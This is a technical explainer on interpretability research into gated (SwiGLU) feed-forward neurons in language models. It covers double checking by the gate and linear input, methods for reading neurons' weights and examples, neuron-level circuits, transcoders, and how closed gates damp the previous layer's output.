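Because s and m are squared, a bilinear neuron responds identically to x and −x. This can be useful. Pearce and colleagues analysed a network that had to label an image as true if it resembled a certain handwritten "1" or its negative. One eigenvector was enough to reproduce the rule, since squaring treats a match and an inverted match alike. But a neuron meant to detect "well" should not respond to strong evidence against "well" as it does to strong evidence for it.

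SiLU largely solves this problem. Since SiLU(t) is t × sigmoid(t), the activation of a SwiGLU neuron is the quadratic form multiplied by sigmoid(g · x). This factor is close to 1 for large positive gate readings and close to 0 for very negative ones. With the orthogonal pair above, the bilinear neuron gives 4 for both (2, 2) and (−2, −2), while the SwiGLU neuron gives 3.52 and 0.48. SiLU also means that the gate and the linear input are no longer interchangeable, because the sigmoid factor depends only on the gate reading.

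Trained models use the range in which this factor is close to 1. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing large positive gate values in trained SwiGLU models of two sizes reduced their performance. However, models learned almost as well as SwiGLU models when they were trained from the start with a gate function that peaks at a reading of about 0.88 and then declines. The near-quadratic range is therefore important to models that have learned to use it, but training can apparently adapt to a different curve.

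### How much selectivity the second reading adds

The quadrant where both readings are positive still contains a quarter of all evenly spread inputs, while "well" is the next word far less often than that. Two positive readings alone can't make a precise detector, so the neuron's precision has to come mostly from the size of its response.

We can estimate how much double checking helps by comparing two neurons that detect the same concept. The single-check neuron uses the concept's direction for both weights, so its response is s² when s is positive. The double-check neuron has two orthogonal weights whose sum points along the concept. We double its output so that both neurons respond equally to the pure concept, which makes its response s² − m². We leave out the SiLU factor and assume evenly spread inputs, scaled so that s and m behave like independent standard normal variables.

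A pure concept produces a response of 9 at s = 3. On random inputs, the single-check neuron exceeds this response when s exceeds 3, which happens for about one input in 740. The double-check neuron exceeds it only when s² exceeds 9 + m², which happens for about one in 1,070. Double checking therefore removes roughly 30% of these false alarms. The improvement is modest because m² is usually small compared with 9 when the input is random.

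The veto helps more against particular concepts that are easy to confuse with the right one. If another concept has a cosine of 0.5 with the gate weight and 0 with the linear input weight, the single-check neuron responds to it with an eighth of its full strength, and the double-check neuron doesn't respond. But if the other concept overlaps equally with both weights, m is zero and the second reading gives no protection. In a model with superposition, where many concepts overlap slightly, the benefit of double checking therefore depends on which concepts lie along g − u.

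### One concept or two

We can't tell from a right angle between the gate and the linear input whether they test for one concept or two. In the "review" example, the gate tests for a separate condition, and neuron 31.2135 of OLMo-7B may work the same way. Its gate responds to single letters and symbols, and its linear input and output weights distinguish Chinese or Japanese characters from Latin letters with diacritics. Gerstner and Schütze tentatively suggest that the neuron helps choose the right script when the text isn't English and contains isolated letters.

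Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, built this division into the architecture. A separate gating network selects a few neurons from a large pool, and each selected neuron is purely linear. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, adding the Swish function to these neurons worsened perplexity from 18.2 to 20.6. This suggests that it can be enough for a language model's gate to select which linear neurons take part, without a second test of the same concept.

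The alternative is double checking, which Gerstner and Schütze attribute to three of their six example neurons. For each of the three, the table lists the tokens that best match each reading weight and the angle between the two weights.

| Neuron | Angle of g and u | Gate weight | Linear input weight | Output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.9766 | 62° | towards "well", away from "far" and "high" | towards "well" | towards "well" |
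| 29.10900 | 60° | towards "today" and "nowadays", away from "these" | away from "these" | towards "these" |
| 29.4180 | 92° | towards "here" and "therein", away from "there" and "we" | towards "here" and "in" | towards "there" |

Neuron 28.9766 is a conditional enrichment neuron that promotes "well" when both readings indicate that the residual stream already favors it. Its largest activation in 20 million tokens was 18.63, on "Oh" where the text continued with ", well". Its largest negative activation was only −3.66, in a sentence about understanding people "more fully".

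Both weights clearly test for the same word, but they are 62° apart, which is far from orthogonal. The eigenvalues are about 0.74 and −0.26, so the veto is only about a third as strong as the positive response. The gate also reads against "far" and "high", which fit after "as" the way "well" does, in phrases like "as well as" and "as far as". It may therefore help to separate "well" from these words, though that is a guess from a short list of tokens.

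Neuron 29.10900 promotes "these" when the model isn't already predicting that word. Both of its reading weights point away from "these", so both readings can be positive when the residual stream also points away from it. The neuron then adds "these" to the stream. Its largest activation, 12.79, came at the end of a sentence about how quickly social media tools come and go. The next token was a full stop, but "these days" would have been a natural continuation.

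Gerstner and Schütze classify this as double checking because both weights test for the absence of "these". But the gate also responds to "today" and "nowadays". If we removed "these" from the gate weight, the gate could still test whether an expression for the present time is due. This neuron therefore seems to combine double checking with a test for a separate condition.

**Neuron 29.4180** is the only one of the three whose reading weights are almost exactly orthogonal. It promotes "there", and its largest activation was 14.41, on "or" in "here or there". Gerstner and Schütze think that the two weights detect different aspects of one concept, that an expression of place should come next.

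This neuron is the best evidence that orthogonal weights can double-check. Two unrelated weights could easily be at an angle of 92° by chance, but it would be a strange coincidence for both to have "here" among their best-matching tokens. However, "an expression of place" is broad, so one could also describe the gate as testing for "here" rather than "there", and the linear input as testing for place words in general.

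Lists of top tokens leave a lot of room for such interpretations. Three kinds of evidence would be more decisive:

- **Overlap between the weights.** We can count how many top tokens the gate and the linear input of each neuron share. If double checking is common, real pairs should share more tokens than mismatched pairs from the same layer.
- **Cases where the readings disagree.** If the gate tests for a separate condition, it should often be open when there is no evidence for the linear input's concept. A verb can be due without any leaning towards "review", for instance. If the neuron double-checks, such cases should mostly be near misses, like "Paris" used for a government. GLUScope already collects the examples needed for this comparison.
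- **Editing one weight.** We can remove the supposed common concept from the gate weight alone and measure how the neuron responds to the same texts. The response should fall sharply if the gate was testing for that concept, and hardly change if it was testing for something else.

Such edits can be quite precise. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits weight vectors into parts that each correspond to a set of tokens. Removing the part that matched an input almost stopped the neuron from firing on it. Removing one part of an output weight made that part's tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different part of the same weight made them 14% to 24% more frequent. For neuron 29.4180, one could remove "here" from the gate weight and see whether the neuron still responds to "here or".

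### Does selectivity explain why conditional neurons are common?

Gerstner and Schütze tentatively suggest that conditional neurons may outnumber unconditional ones because they detect more precisely. The geometry supports the premise of greater precision, since a second reading direction narrows the region of inputs that produce strong positive responses. But the angles between the reading directions are weak evidence for the explanation, because they would also arise by chance.

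The cosines between gate and linear input are mostly concentrated around zero, which corresponds to an angle of about 90°. Selectivity doesn't explain this angle either. If only a small region mattered, training should push the angle well past 90° on the side of the response that the model uses, until the response became too weak. Because of the sign symmetry, the cosines would then be clearly positive or clearly negative.

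A better argument for the claim is that aligned gates are rare. Since training aligned so many linear inputs with their outputs, it could presumably have aligned the gates too, as it did in a small number of depletion neurons. Their rarity suggests that most neurons gain little from an aligned gate, and the loss of selectivity could be one reason.

Double checking need not be the main reason for a neuron to read two directions. An aligned neuron uses two weight vectors to read one direction, and it can never subtract its output weight, since t² × sigmoid(t) is never negative. A neuron with a separate condition avoids both limitations, even if it doesn't double-check anything. Even if gates and linear inputs across a whole layer shared more tokens than mismatched pairs do, this would establish that double checking is common, but the right angles between gates and linear inputs could still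 be left over from the random starting weights.

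## Finding out what a given neuron detects

The quickest way to find out what a neuron detects is to read its weights, which requires no text. Another way is to collect the passages that activate it, which means running the model on millions of tokens. To test whether the neuron matters for a particular answer, researchers have to change its activation and see whether the answer changes. They can also start from a concept, such as French text, and search for neurons that track it, as the section on language and topic describes.

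### Reading the weights as tokens

Vocabulary projection scores every token in the model's vocabulary by taking the dot product of the token's unembedding vector with a weight vector. The weight vector points towards the highest-scoring tokens and away from the lowest-scoring ones. The earlier descriptions of weights that point towards "well" or away from "these" come from this method.

At least in the last layer, the scores of an output weight are the amounts by which the neuron changes each token's score when its activation is 1, apart from a final rescaling. For the two reading weights, the method assumes that the residual stream already contains a guess about the next token. This assumption is reasonable in late layers, but in early layers the stream still mostly represents the current token.

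For early layers, Gerstner and Schütze therefore also tried the input embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token in the model. Based on the unembedding vectors, neuron 4.5772 of OLMo-7B appears to predict "ian", as in "Egyptian". When its three weight vectors are compared with the input embeddings instead, "Egypt" is among the top tokens for all three, and the neuron does activate on "Egypt".

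Projection can also suggest what the gate and the linear input each detect. In neuron 25.10496, the linear input and output weights correspond to tokens that start with "v". The gate weight corresponds to possible endings of such words, like "antage" and "intage". The gate and the linear input seem to detect different parts of the same words, so we could count this as one concept or two.

### Splitting a weight vector into channels

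If a weight vector combines several concepts, its top tokens may show only the strongest one. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* makes its weight edits with ROTATE, a method that splits the vector into "vocabulary channels", each representing a small set of tokens.

ROTATE searches for directions whose token scores have high kurtosis. If the scores z have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their kurtosis is the average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and large when a few tokens score far above or below the rest. Earlier research had identified neurons that each encode a single concept. Their median kurtosis was at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

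For a weight vector w, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector h and reflect w across the plane at right angles to it. The result, v = w − 2(w · h)/|h|² × h, has the same length as w but a different direction.
2. Project v onto the vocabulary and compute the kurtosis K of the scores.
3. Adjust h by gradient descent to minimise −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(v, w). The first term favours directions in which few tokens stand out, and the rest keeps v close to w. The constant λ sets the balance.
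4. Save v as a channel, exclude the tokens that stood out, and start again with a new h.

Repeated searches mostly found the same direction without the exclusion in step 4. With the exclusion, 50 rounds produced channels that together reconstructed the original weight with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

The main tests split the gate weights of 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two layers of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into channels. A language model described each channel from its top tokens and some example texts. It then wrote 40 new texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the texts that fitted.

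Between 46% and 71% of channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. The study also tested features from sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The features closest to each gate weight passed in 33% to 49% of cases.

In a second test, a judge model read a text that strongly activated a neuron and picked the matching channel's description from five candidates. It was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The channels therefore carry information about the neurons, but many individual channels don't predict what a neuron does.

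The tokens in a channel are weak evidence on their own. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the plain projection, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. The paper takes this to mean that ROTATE finds concepts that plain projection misses. But unrelated tokens would also have a median rank near the middle of the vocabulary, so the case for the method depends on the behavioural tests. ROTATE also can't describe neurons that work outside the vocabulary directions, such as those that regulate the model's confidence.

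### Examples for each combination of signs

The activation-based approach is to run the model on a lot of text and keep the passages on which a neuron responds most strongly. GLUScope does this separately for each sign combination. Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts in Dolma, its training corpus, cutting each text off at 1,024 tokens. The run took about five days on one graphics card.

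The resulting dataset contains the frequency, averages and 16 most extreme examples for every neuron and sign combination. It lists examples separately for the gate reading, its SiLU value, the linear input reading and the final activation. No text appears twice in the same list, so one unusual document can't fill it.

The separation matters because a neuron's positive and negative activations can have unrelated meanings. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* gives the example of neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it. The neuron activates positively on technical text about negation and polarity, such as comparison operators in C code, and negatively on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817".

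### Neuron 31.9634

A neuron's weights can suggest behaviour that its examples don't show. In the "again" neuron of OLMo-7B, the two readings have opposite signs on most tokens, although the weights suggest that they should usually have the same sign. With the signs used in GLUScope, both reading weights point away from "again" and the output weight points towards it.

| Gate | Linear input | Share of tokens | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
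|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | positive | about 15%, including the next row | raises its score | no clear pattern |
| closed | positive | see above | lowers it slightly | no clear pattern |
| open | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | the next token is usually an adverb like "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| closed | negative | 17.3% | raises it slightly | "again" is the next token or a plausible one |

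In the most common case, the neuron makes "again" less likely. The strongest activation of this kind, −5.12, came just before "Meanwhile". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron may keep "again" from competing with similar adverbs.

The strongest positive activation with an open gate was 3.48, on "door" before "often", and the next strongest was on the end of "volcanoes" before "body". Neither has an obvious connection to "again". Gerstner and Schütze explain these activations by superposition: the stream may point away from "again" by accident, because unrelated concepts overlap with that direction, and the neuron then corrects the error.

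The examples are clearest when both readings are negative, as on "once" where "once again" would fit. The stream already favours "again" here, and the neuron strengthens this because two negative factors multiply to give a positive activation. The largest such activation is only 1.58.

Because SiLU never goes below −0.278, this activation requires a linear input reading of about −5.7 or lower. The gate reading can't have been very negative, or SiLU would have been close to zero. The neuron therefore supports "again" most when the linear input indicates it strongly and the gate indicates it only weakly. If both readings indicated it very strongly, the neuron would do almost nothing.

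This account fits the weights and the examples, but it is based on very few cases. Both readings were negative on about 3.5 million tokens, or 17% of the total, and the list of strongest activations includes only 16 of them. "Again" can't be a plausible next word that often, so most of these cases must involve something else. Gerstner and Schütze also didn't test whether removing the neuron made "again" less likely after "once".

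### The objection that neurons are the wrong unit

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are worth interpreting. If features are in superposition, each may be spread over several neurons, and a description of one neuron would combine parts of unrelated features. Sparse autoencoders became popular because researchers expected their units to mix unrelated features less.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tracing circuits requires this change of units. A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. If each step of a computation were spread over many neurons, a circuit made of neurons would have to be very large.

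Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should prefer "is". The researchers scored each neuron's contribution to this preference on 300 sentence pairs, kept the neurons with the highest scores, and replaced the activations of all others with their averages. On 40 new pairs, they then measured two things:

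- **Faithfulness** is the share of the model's preference that remains when only the circuit works normally. The ideal value is 1.
- **Completeness** is the share that remains when the circuit itself is replaced by averages and everything else works normally. The ideal value is 0, because then nothing outside the circuit can do the same job.

About 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both measures, and around 100 were enough to control the behaviour. The model has 458,752 neurons at each token position. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

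Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because they often used the layer's output vector, whose coordinates mix the contributions of all neurons. Circuits made of these coordinates had to be about 100 times as large as circuits made of neurons.

They had also used integrated gradients, a noisier way of assigning credit that averages the effect of small changes at several points between two activation values. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their current values, so the rest becomes linear and one backward pass is enough.

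Gated neurons need an extra rule. When a gate value a multiplies a linear input reading b, ordinary gradient-based attribution credits each factor with the full product ab, for a total of 2ab. RelP halves both shares, so the total is ab. It therefore always splits the credit equally between the gate and the linear input, even if one sets a condition and the other carries the content.

A small circuit shows that the neurons relevant to a behaviour can be few enough to study one by one. It doesn't prove that each neuron has a single meaning, because the test covers only one narrow contrast, and a neuron that helps choose between "is" and "are" may do many different things in other texts.

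### From Dallas to Austin

The same paper traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high scores. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

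Each group was tested by multiplying its activations by a constant. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, all except "state". With the "Texas" group suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

Changing a single "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. The neuron's relevant activations are negative, so a search for its strongest positive examples would not have revealed this role.

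This is stronger evidence than a list of examples, because changing the neurons changed the answer in the expected way. But some neurons don't match their group's label. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to words that end in "un". The meaning "Dallas" or "Austin" may come from the combination of neurons, which would be consistent with the objection.

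### Transcoder features that turn out to be neurons

More evidence comes from transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Researchers often use these features as a more interpretable substitute for neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features closely match individual gated neurons. To compare the two, they split each neuron by the sign of its activation. When the gate is wide open, the activation's sensitivity to changes in the input is roughly

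(u · x) × g + (g · x) × u

If both readings are positive and equally large, this vector points along g + u. If the linear input reading is equally large but negative, the activation becomes more negative as the stream moves along g − u. A neuron therefore counts as two features, one that reads g + u and writes d, and another that reads g − u and writes −d. Writing the neuron as a quadratic form gives the same sum and difference directions.

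Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. They examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, 8.9% of the features two thirds of the way through the model were neuron features, but they accounted for 63.8% of all feature activations. In other transcoders at the same relative depth, neuron features accounted for between 38% and 83% of activations, usually more than half.

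Neuron features were also more reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features from different random starting points, roughly 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. In transcoders with a million features, 22,000 appeared in both, but slightly fewer than half were neuron features.

A transcoder learns to imitate a layer whose output is a sum of neuron outputs, so it isn't very surprising that it rediscovers neurons, and this doesn't show that neurons have clean meanings. But the result weakens the argument that transcoders provide an alternative to neurons, because much of what they find in late layers is the neurons themselves.

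Translating a conditional neuron into features also loses information. Suppose the gate weight g is (1, 0) and the linear input weight u is (0, 1). The inputs (2, 2) and (4, 0) both give a reading of 4 along g + u, but the neuron's activation is 3.52 for the first and zero for the second, because the second has a linear input reading of zero. A feature that reads only the sum therefore can't distinguish an input that meets the neuron's condition from one with a strong gate reading and no linear input reading.

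Transcoders still have advantages. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, they also found three neurons that responded to the colour red among other things, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons to detect red more cleanly. Some concepts seem to be spread over several neurons.

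### What the strongest examples hide

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easily an automated judge could match examples to the right neuron or transcoder feature. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples came from the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably when the examples came from the whole range. A neuron can therefore seem to have one meaning when it activates most strongly, yet respond to several things at ordinary activation levels.

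The ROTATE study found the same weakness in descriptions based on top examples. It compared them with descriptions assembled from the channels of the gate and linear input weights. A judge asked to explain activations ranked 100th to 500th preferred the channel-based descriptions to the best example-based ones in 63% to 69% of comparisons. On the strongest activations, the channel-based descriptions nearly tied with a simpler baseline that combined top examples with plain vocabulary projection.

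Looking only at strong activations also gives a misleading picture of the gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that negative gate readings are uncommon in most neurons. This is plausible for the strong activations they studied, but when Dam and Gopalakrishnan looked at all tokens, they found that most gates were closed.

The choice of neurons is another problem. Gerstner and Schütze hand-picked six examples from the last few layers. They also looked at several neurons in layer 4, such as the "Egypt" neuron, but chose these "for not very systematic reasons", such as a strong response to a particular name.

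Early layers may also be harder to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the judge matched texts to ROTATE channels correctly 36% of the time in layer 8 and 55% in layer 18. Gemma 3 4B has almost no neuron features in its early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may combine more concepts, but the transcoders' training could also be the cause.

A fairer test would sample conditional neurons at random from every layer and show examples from the whole range of activations, separately for each sign combination. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger already shows examples from different activation ranges for GPT-2 small, a model without gates. GLUScope separates examples by the four sign combinations but includes only those with the most extreme activations.

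## What a neuron does when its gate is closed

Most gates in trained models are closed at any given token, so each layer produces thousands of small activations from closed-gate neurons at once. These activations rarely appear in lists of a neuron's strongest examples, but treating them as zero would miss their combined effect. In gated models, they don't mostly average out the way they would if they pointed in random directions.

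### How a closed gate reverses a neuron

When a verb is due, the conditional enrichment neuron for "review" strengthens the existing leaning towards or away from that word. If the context is mild evidence against a verb, the gate value is slightly negative, and the neuron subtracts a little of what it reads instead of adding more. Gerstner and Schütze point out that the two conditional classes then switch behaviour. The conditional enrichment neuron counteracts the existing leaning, and a conditional depletion neuron strengthens it. The class names therefore describe what a neuron does while its gate is open.

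The same holds for a pure enrichment neuron, with all three weights along "review". Its gate closes when the stream points away from "review". The gate's output and the linear input are then both negative, so their product, the activation, is positive. The neuron therefore adds "review" and pushes the stream back towards neutral. In general, a strengthening neuron with a closed gate writes in the opposite direction to what its linear input reads.

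This reversal seems poorly suited to ruling a word out, because it is strongest when the evidence against a verb is fairly mild and almost disappears when that evidence is overwhelming.

Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation in OLMo-7B between a neuron's linear input-output cosine and how often its gate is open, so the neurons that would most clearly add what they read tend to have gates that are usually closed. On a typical token, a conditional enrichment neuron either does very little or slightly subtracts what it reads instead of adding it.

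Researchers had often assumed that GELU and Swish were practically the same as ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze believed they were the first to show that negative Swish values can play a crucial role, but their main example was a single neuron, the "again" neuron 31.9634. Evidence that these values have a large combined effect came from research on a different question, why neighbouring layers partly undo each other's effects.

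### The claim that layers reject each other's output

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream at the same token. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the outputs of neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with an average cosine of about −0.2, much further from zero than expected by chance. If each layer built on the previous one, these outputs should be unrelated or point in similar directions. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average, nor did neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

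The researchers also multiplied one layer's output by different factors before the next layer received it. The larger the factor, the more strongly the next layer's own output opposed it, so the next layer was responding to that output directly. Most of this opposition came from the feed-forward parts. The outputs of different attention parts tended to point in the same direction.

Patrawala and colleagues suggested that layers "propose and reject". In the number "1,808,202", one layer might propose "hundred", "thousand" and "million" at the token "202". The next layer would then use context gathered through attention to remove the wrong ones. This fits their finding that neighbouring layers oppose each other more often at tokens that depend on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break had an average of 12.4 clearly opposed layer pairs, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

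They saw further support in the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. In the symmetric part of this matrix, an eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer completely cancels a change in the corresponding direction, 0 means that it leaves the change alone, and a positive value means that it reinforces the change. They picked the fifty eigenvectors that carried most of the previous layer's output and found two clusters of eigenvalues, near −1 and near +0.5. They concluded that the layer removes some components selectively, since uniform shrinking would produce a single cluster. They said that they had not tested the propose-and-reject hypothesis itself.

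If the hypothesis is right, we could learn which features a model rejects by looking at what the next layer cancels. Dam and Gopalakrishnan challenge this conclusion in *Closed Gates Leak*.

### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran a layer's feed-forward part twice at each token, once on its normal input and once with the previous layer's output subtracted from that input. Let v be the previous layer's output, v̂ the same vector scaled to length 1, and y the stream just before the feed-forward part rescales and reads it. If the layer's attention part adds a and its feed-forward part adds m(y), three numbers describe what the layer writes along v:

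A = v̂ · a / |v|

C = v̂ · m(y − v) / |v|

D = v̂ · (m(y − v) − m(y)) / |v|

A is the contribution of attention. C, the co-writing, is the feed-forward part's output along v when it receives its input without v. D, the damping, is the amount by which that output drops once v is put back. The layer's total output along v, in units of v's own length, is

A + C − D

The layer cancels part of v when this sum is negative, that is, when the damping exceeds the other two terms combined. In Llama-3.2-1B, A = −0.022, C = 0.275 and D = 0.497. If the previous layer writes a vector of length 1, the next layer would write about a quarter of that vector again if the vector were absent from the feed-forward input. Because the vector is present, the layer writes about 0.5 less, and so removes about a quarter of it.

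The table shows averages over layers in the first half to two thirds of each model, where Patrawala and colleagues had found the effect. Dam and Gopalakrishnan first removed a few unusually large coordinates and the component that all tokens share.

| Model | Attention (A) | Co-writing (C) | Damping (D) | A + C − D | Cosine of neighbouring outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 | −0.222 |
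| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 | −0.184 |
| OLMo-1B | −0.037 | 0.180 | 0.318 | −0.175 | −0.170 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 | −0.035 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| Pythia-160m (no gates) | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 | −0.155 |
| GPT-2 (no gates) | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 | 0.148 |

The formula for the sum is true by definition, so only the sizes of its terms are informative. Across 16 models, damping varied about twice as much as attention and co-writing together. Among the ten gated models, however, those with higher damping also had higher co-writing (correlation 0.81), so damping alone doesn't determine which of them cancel. Dam and Gopalakrishnan leave open what does.

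Their measurements also suggest that the original effect was somewhat smaller than reported. When they ran Patrawala and colleagues' released code on Llama 3.1 8B, the average cosine in the relevant layers was −0.13 instead of about −0.2. Only the most strongly opposed pair reached −0.23.

The opposition is concentrated in neighbouring layers because the next layer removes part of the original output and attention tends to write more along it. Both changes reduce the opposition two layers later, even though the feed-forward part there still damps the original output 90% to 95% as strongly per unit as the layer in between.

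### Which neurons cause the damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan then sorted each layer's neurons into four groups, by whether the gate was open or closed and whether the neuron was strengthening or weakening. The output of the feed-forward part is a sum over neurons, so the damping splits exactly into four parts, one for each group.

| Model | Closed, strengthening | Closed, weakening | Open, strengthening | Open, weakening | Total damping |
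|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.531 | −0.004 | −0.045 | 0.015 | 0.497 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.203 | −0.003 | −0.069 | 0.015 | 0.145 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.227 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.115 | 0.318 |

In all ten gated models, strengthening neurons with closed gates accounted for most or all of the damping, with shares from 71% in OLMo-1B to 140% in TinyLlama. A share can exceed 100% because the total is net of amplification. In TinyLlama, strengthening neurons with closed gates would alone produce a damping of 0.203, but those with open gates amplify what they read and offset 0.069 of it. The net total is 0.145, which makes the closed-gate share 140%.

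Neurons that each read only one direction can together shrink almost everything in the stream. Suppose, for example, two neurons have closed gates with a SiLU value of −0.2. One reads and writes along the first axis, and the other along the second. If the stream contains (3, 4) on these axes, the neurons add −0.6 and −0.8, leaving (2.4, 3.2). The vector is 20% shorter and points in the same direction. The same would happen to any other vector in the plane of these two axes if the gate values stayed the same.

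We can also calculate the effect for a random direction. If the input changes slightly by a vector r and the gate value stays fixed, a neuron's output changes by

SiLU(g · x) × (u · r) × d

Averaged over all directions r of length 1 in a space with n dimensions, the part of this change that lies along r itself is

SiLU(g · x) × (u · d) / n

When a strengthening neuron's gate is closed, this number is negative because SiLU is negative and u · d is positive. Dividing by n makes it tiny for one neuron, but OLMo-1B has 8,192 neurons per layer and only 2,048 dimensions, so the contributions add up. Rescaling the stream changes the size of the effect but not this argument.

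A change in the input also changes the gate value. This second effect depends on g · d instead of u · d and is small in most of these models, which is consistent with conditional neurons having gate and output weights that are far from parallel.

The feed-forward parts of the ten models offset, on average, 15% to 46% of a small random change in the input. In seven models, closed gates accounted for all of this contraction, since the effects of the open gates roughly cancelled out. In Gemma-2B, Phi-3-mini and OLMo-1B, open weakening neurons also contributed noticeably. Between 62% and 78% of the directions that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined shrank, and the rest grew.

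The leak also varied between tokens. Cancellation tended to be greater at tokens where closed strengthening neurons contracted the stream more, even after Dam and Gopalakrishnan controlled for layer, position, word frequency and whether the token was a number or punctuation mark. The relationship was weak in some models and moderate in others, with rank correlations ranging from −0.07 to −0.49.

### Whether the next layer singles out the previous one

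If a layer rejected wrong proposals, it should damp the previous layer's output at that token more than comparable vectors that have nothing to do with the token. Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested this by nudging the input of the feed-forward part in different directions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found the following damping per unit of change:

| Direction of the change | Damping |
|---|---|
| The previous layer's output at this token | 0.263 |
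| The previous layer's output at another token | 0.289 |
| The previous layer's output in another document | 0.296 |
| A random direction | 0.255 |

In all ten gated models, the layer damped its actual output for a token less than its output for a different token, with the ratio of the two between 0.88 and 0.99. The actual output's damping was within 9% of a random direction's in nine models and 20% higher in Phi-3-mini. Layer outputs seem to overlap more than random directions with what neurons read, which would explain why most layer outputs shrink slightly more.

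Dam and Gopalakrishnan also repeated the Jacobian test on the same model and text as Patrawala and colleagues. Among the fifty eigenvectors that carried most of the previous layer's output, 37% had eigenvalues below −0.75 and 29% above 0.25, which matches the two clusters in the original study. When they used the output at another token instead, the shares were 41% and 16%. Strong cancellation is therefore not evidence that the layer has evaluated this particular output.

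The layer still treats the two outputs differently, reinforcing 29% of the components in the current token's output and 16% in the other. A layer might select useful components by protecting them from a contraction that affects everything else. The cancelled part would then be weak evidence of what the model had rejected.

How Patrawala and colleagues chose their examples may also have contributed to the contrast they saw. They compared cases where neighbouring outputs were clearly opposed with cases where the cosine was close to zero. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the layers in the near-zero cases also contracted random directions less. Choosing cases by their cosine therefore selects for layers that are contracting strongly at that token.

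All of these tests concern whole vectors, and an average over a whole vector might not reveal whether a layer rejects a few specific features while shrinking hundreds of others by default. Testing this would require splitting the outputs into individual features and checking whether the wrong ones shrink more than the right ones at the same token. Propose-and-reject therefore remains possible, but cancellation between layers is weak evidence for it.

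### Removing the negative side of the gate

According to the split by neuron group, the damping comes from closed gates, but the split doesn't show what would happen without the leak. To find out, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued pretraining two models while gradually removing the leak. They multiplied every negative SiLU value by a factor that fell from 1 to 0 between 13 million and 131 million tokens, then trained for another 118 million tokens with the factor at 0. They trained control models on the same batches of text with an unchanged SiLU. The table gives the loss, or average surprise per token, in nats (natural-logarithm units).

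| Model | Cosine | Damping | Co-writing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | −0.184 | 0.336 | 0.208 | 2.685 |
| Control, after | −0.170 | 0.320 | 0.202 | 2.723 |
| Without the leak, after | +0.021 | −0.002 | 0.082 | 2.888 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, before | −0.222 | 0.497 | 0.275 | 2.531 |
| Control, after | −0.181 | 0.438 | 0.247 | 2.767 |
| Without the leak, after | +0.148 | −0.079 | 0.108 | 3.108 |

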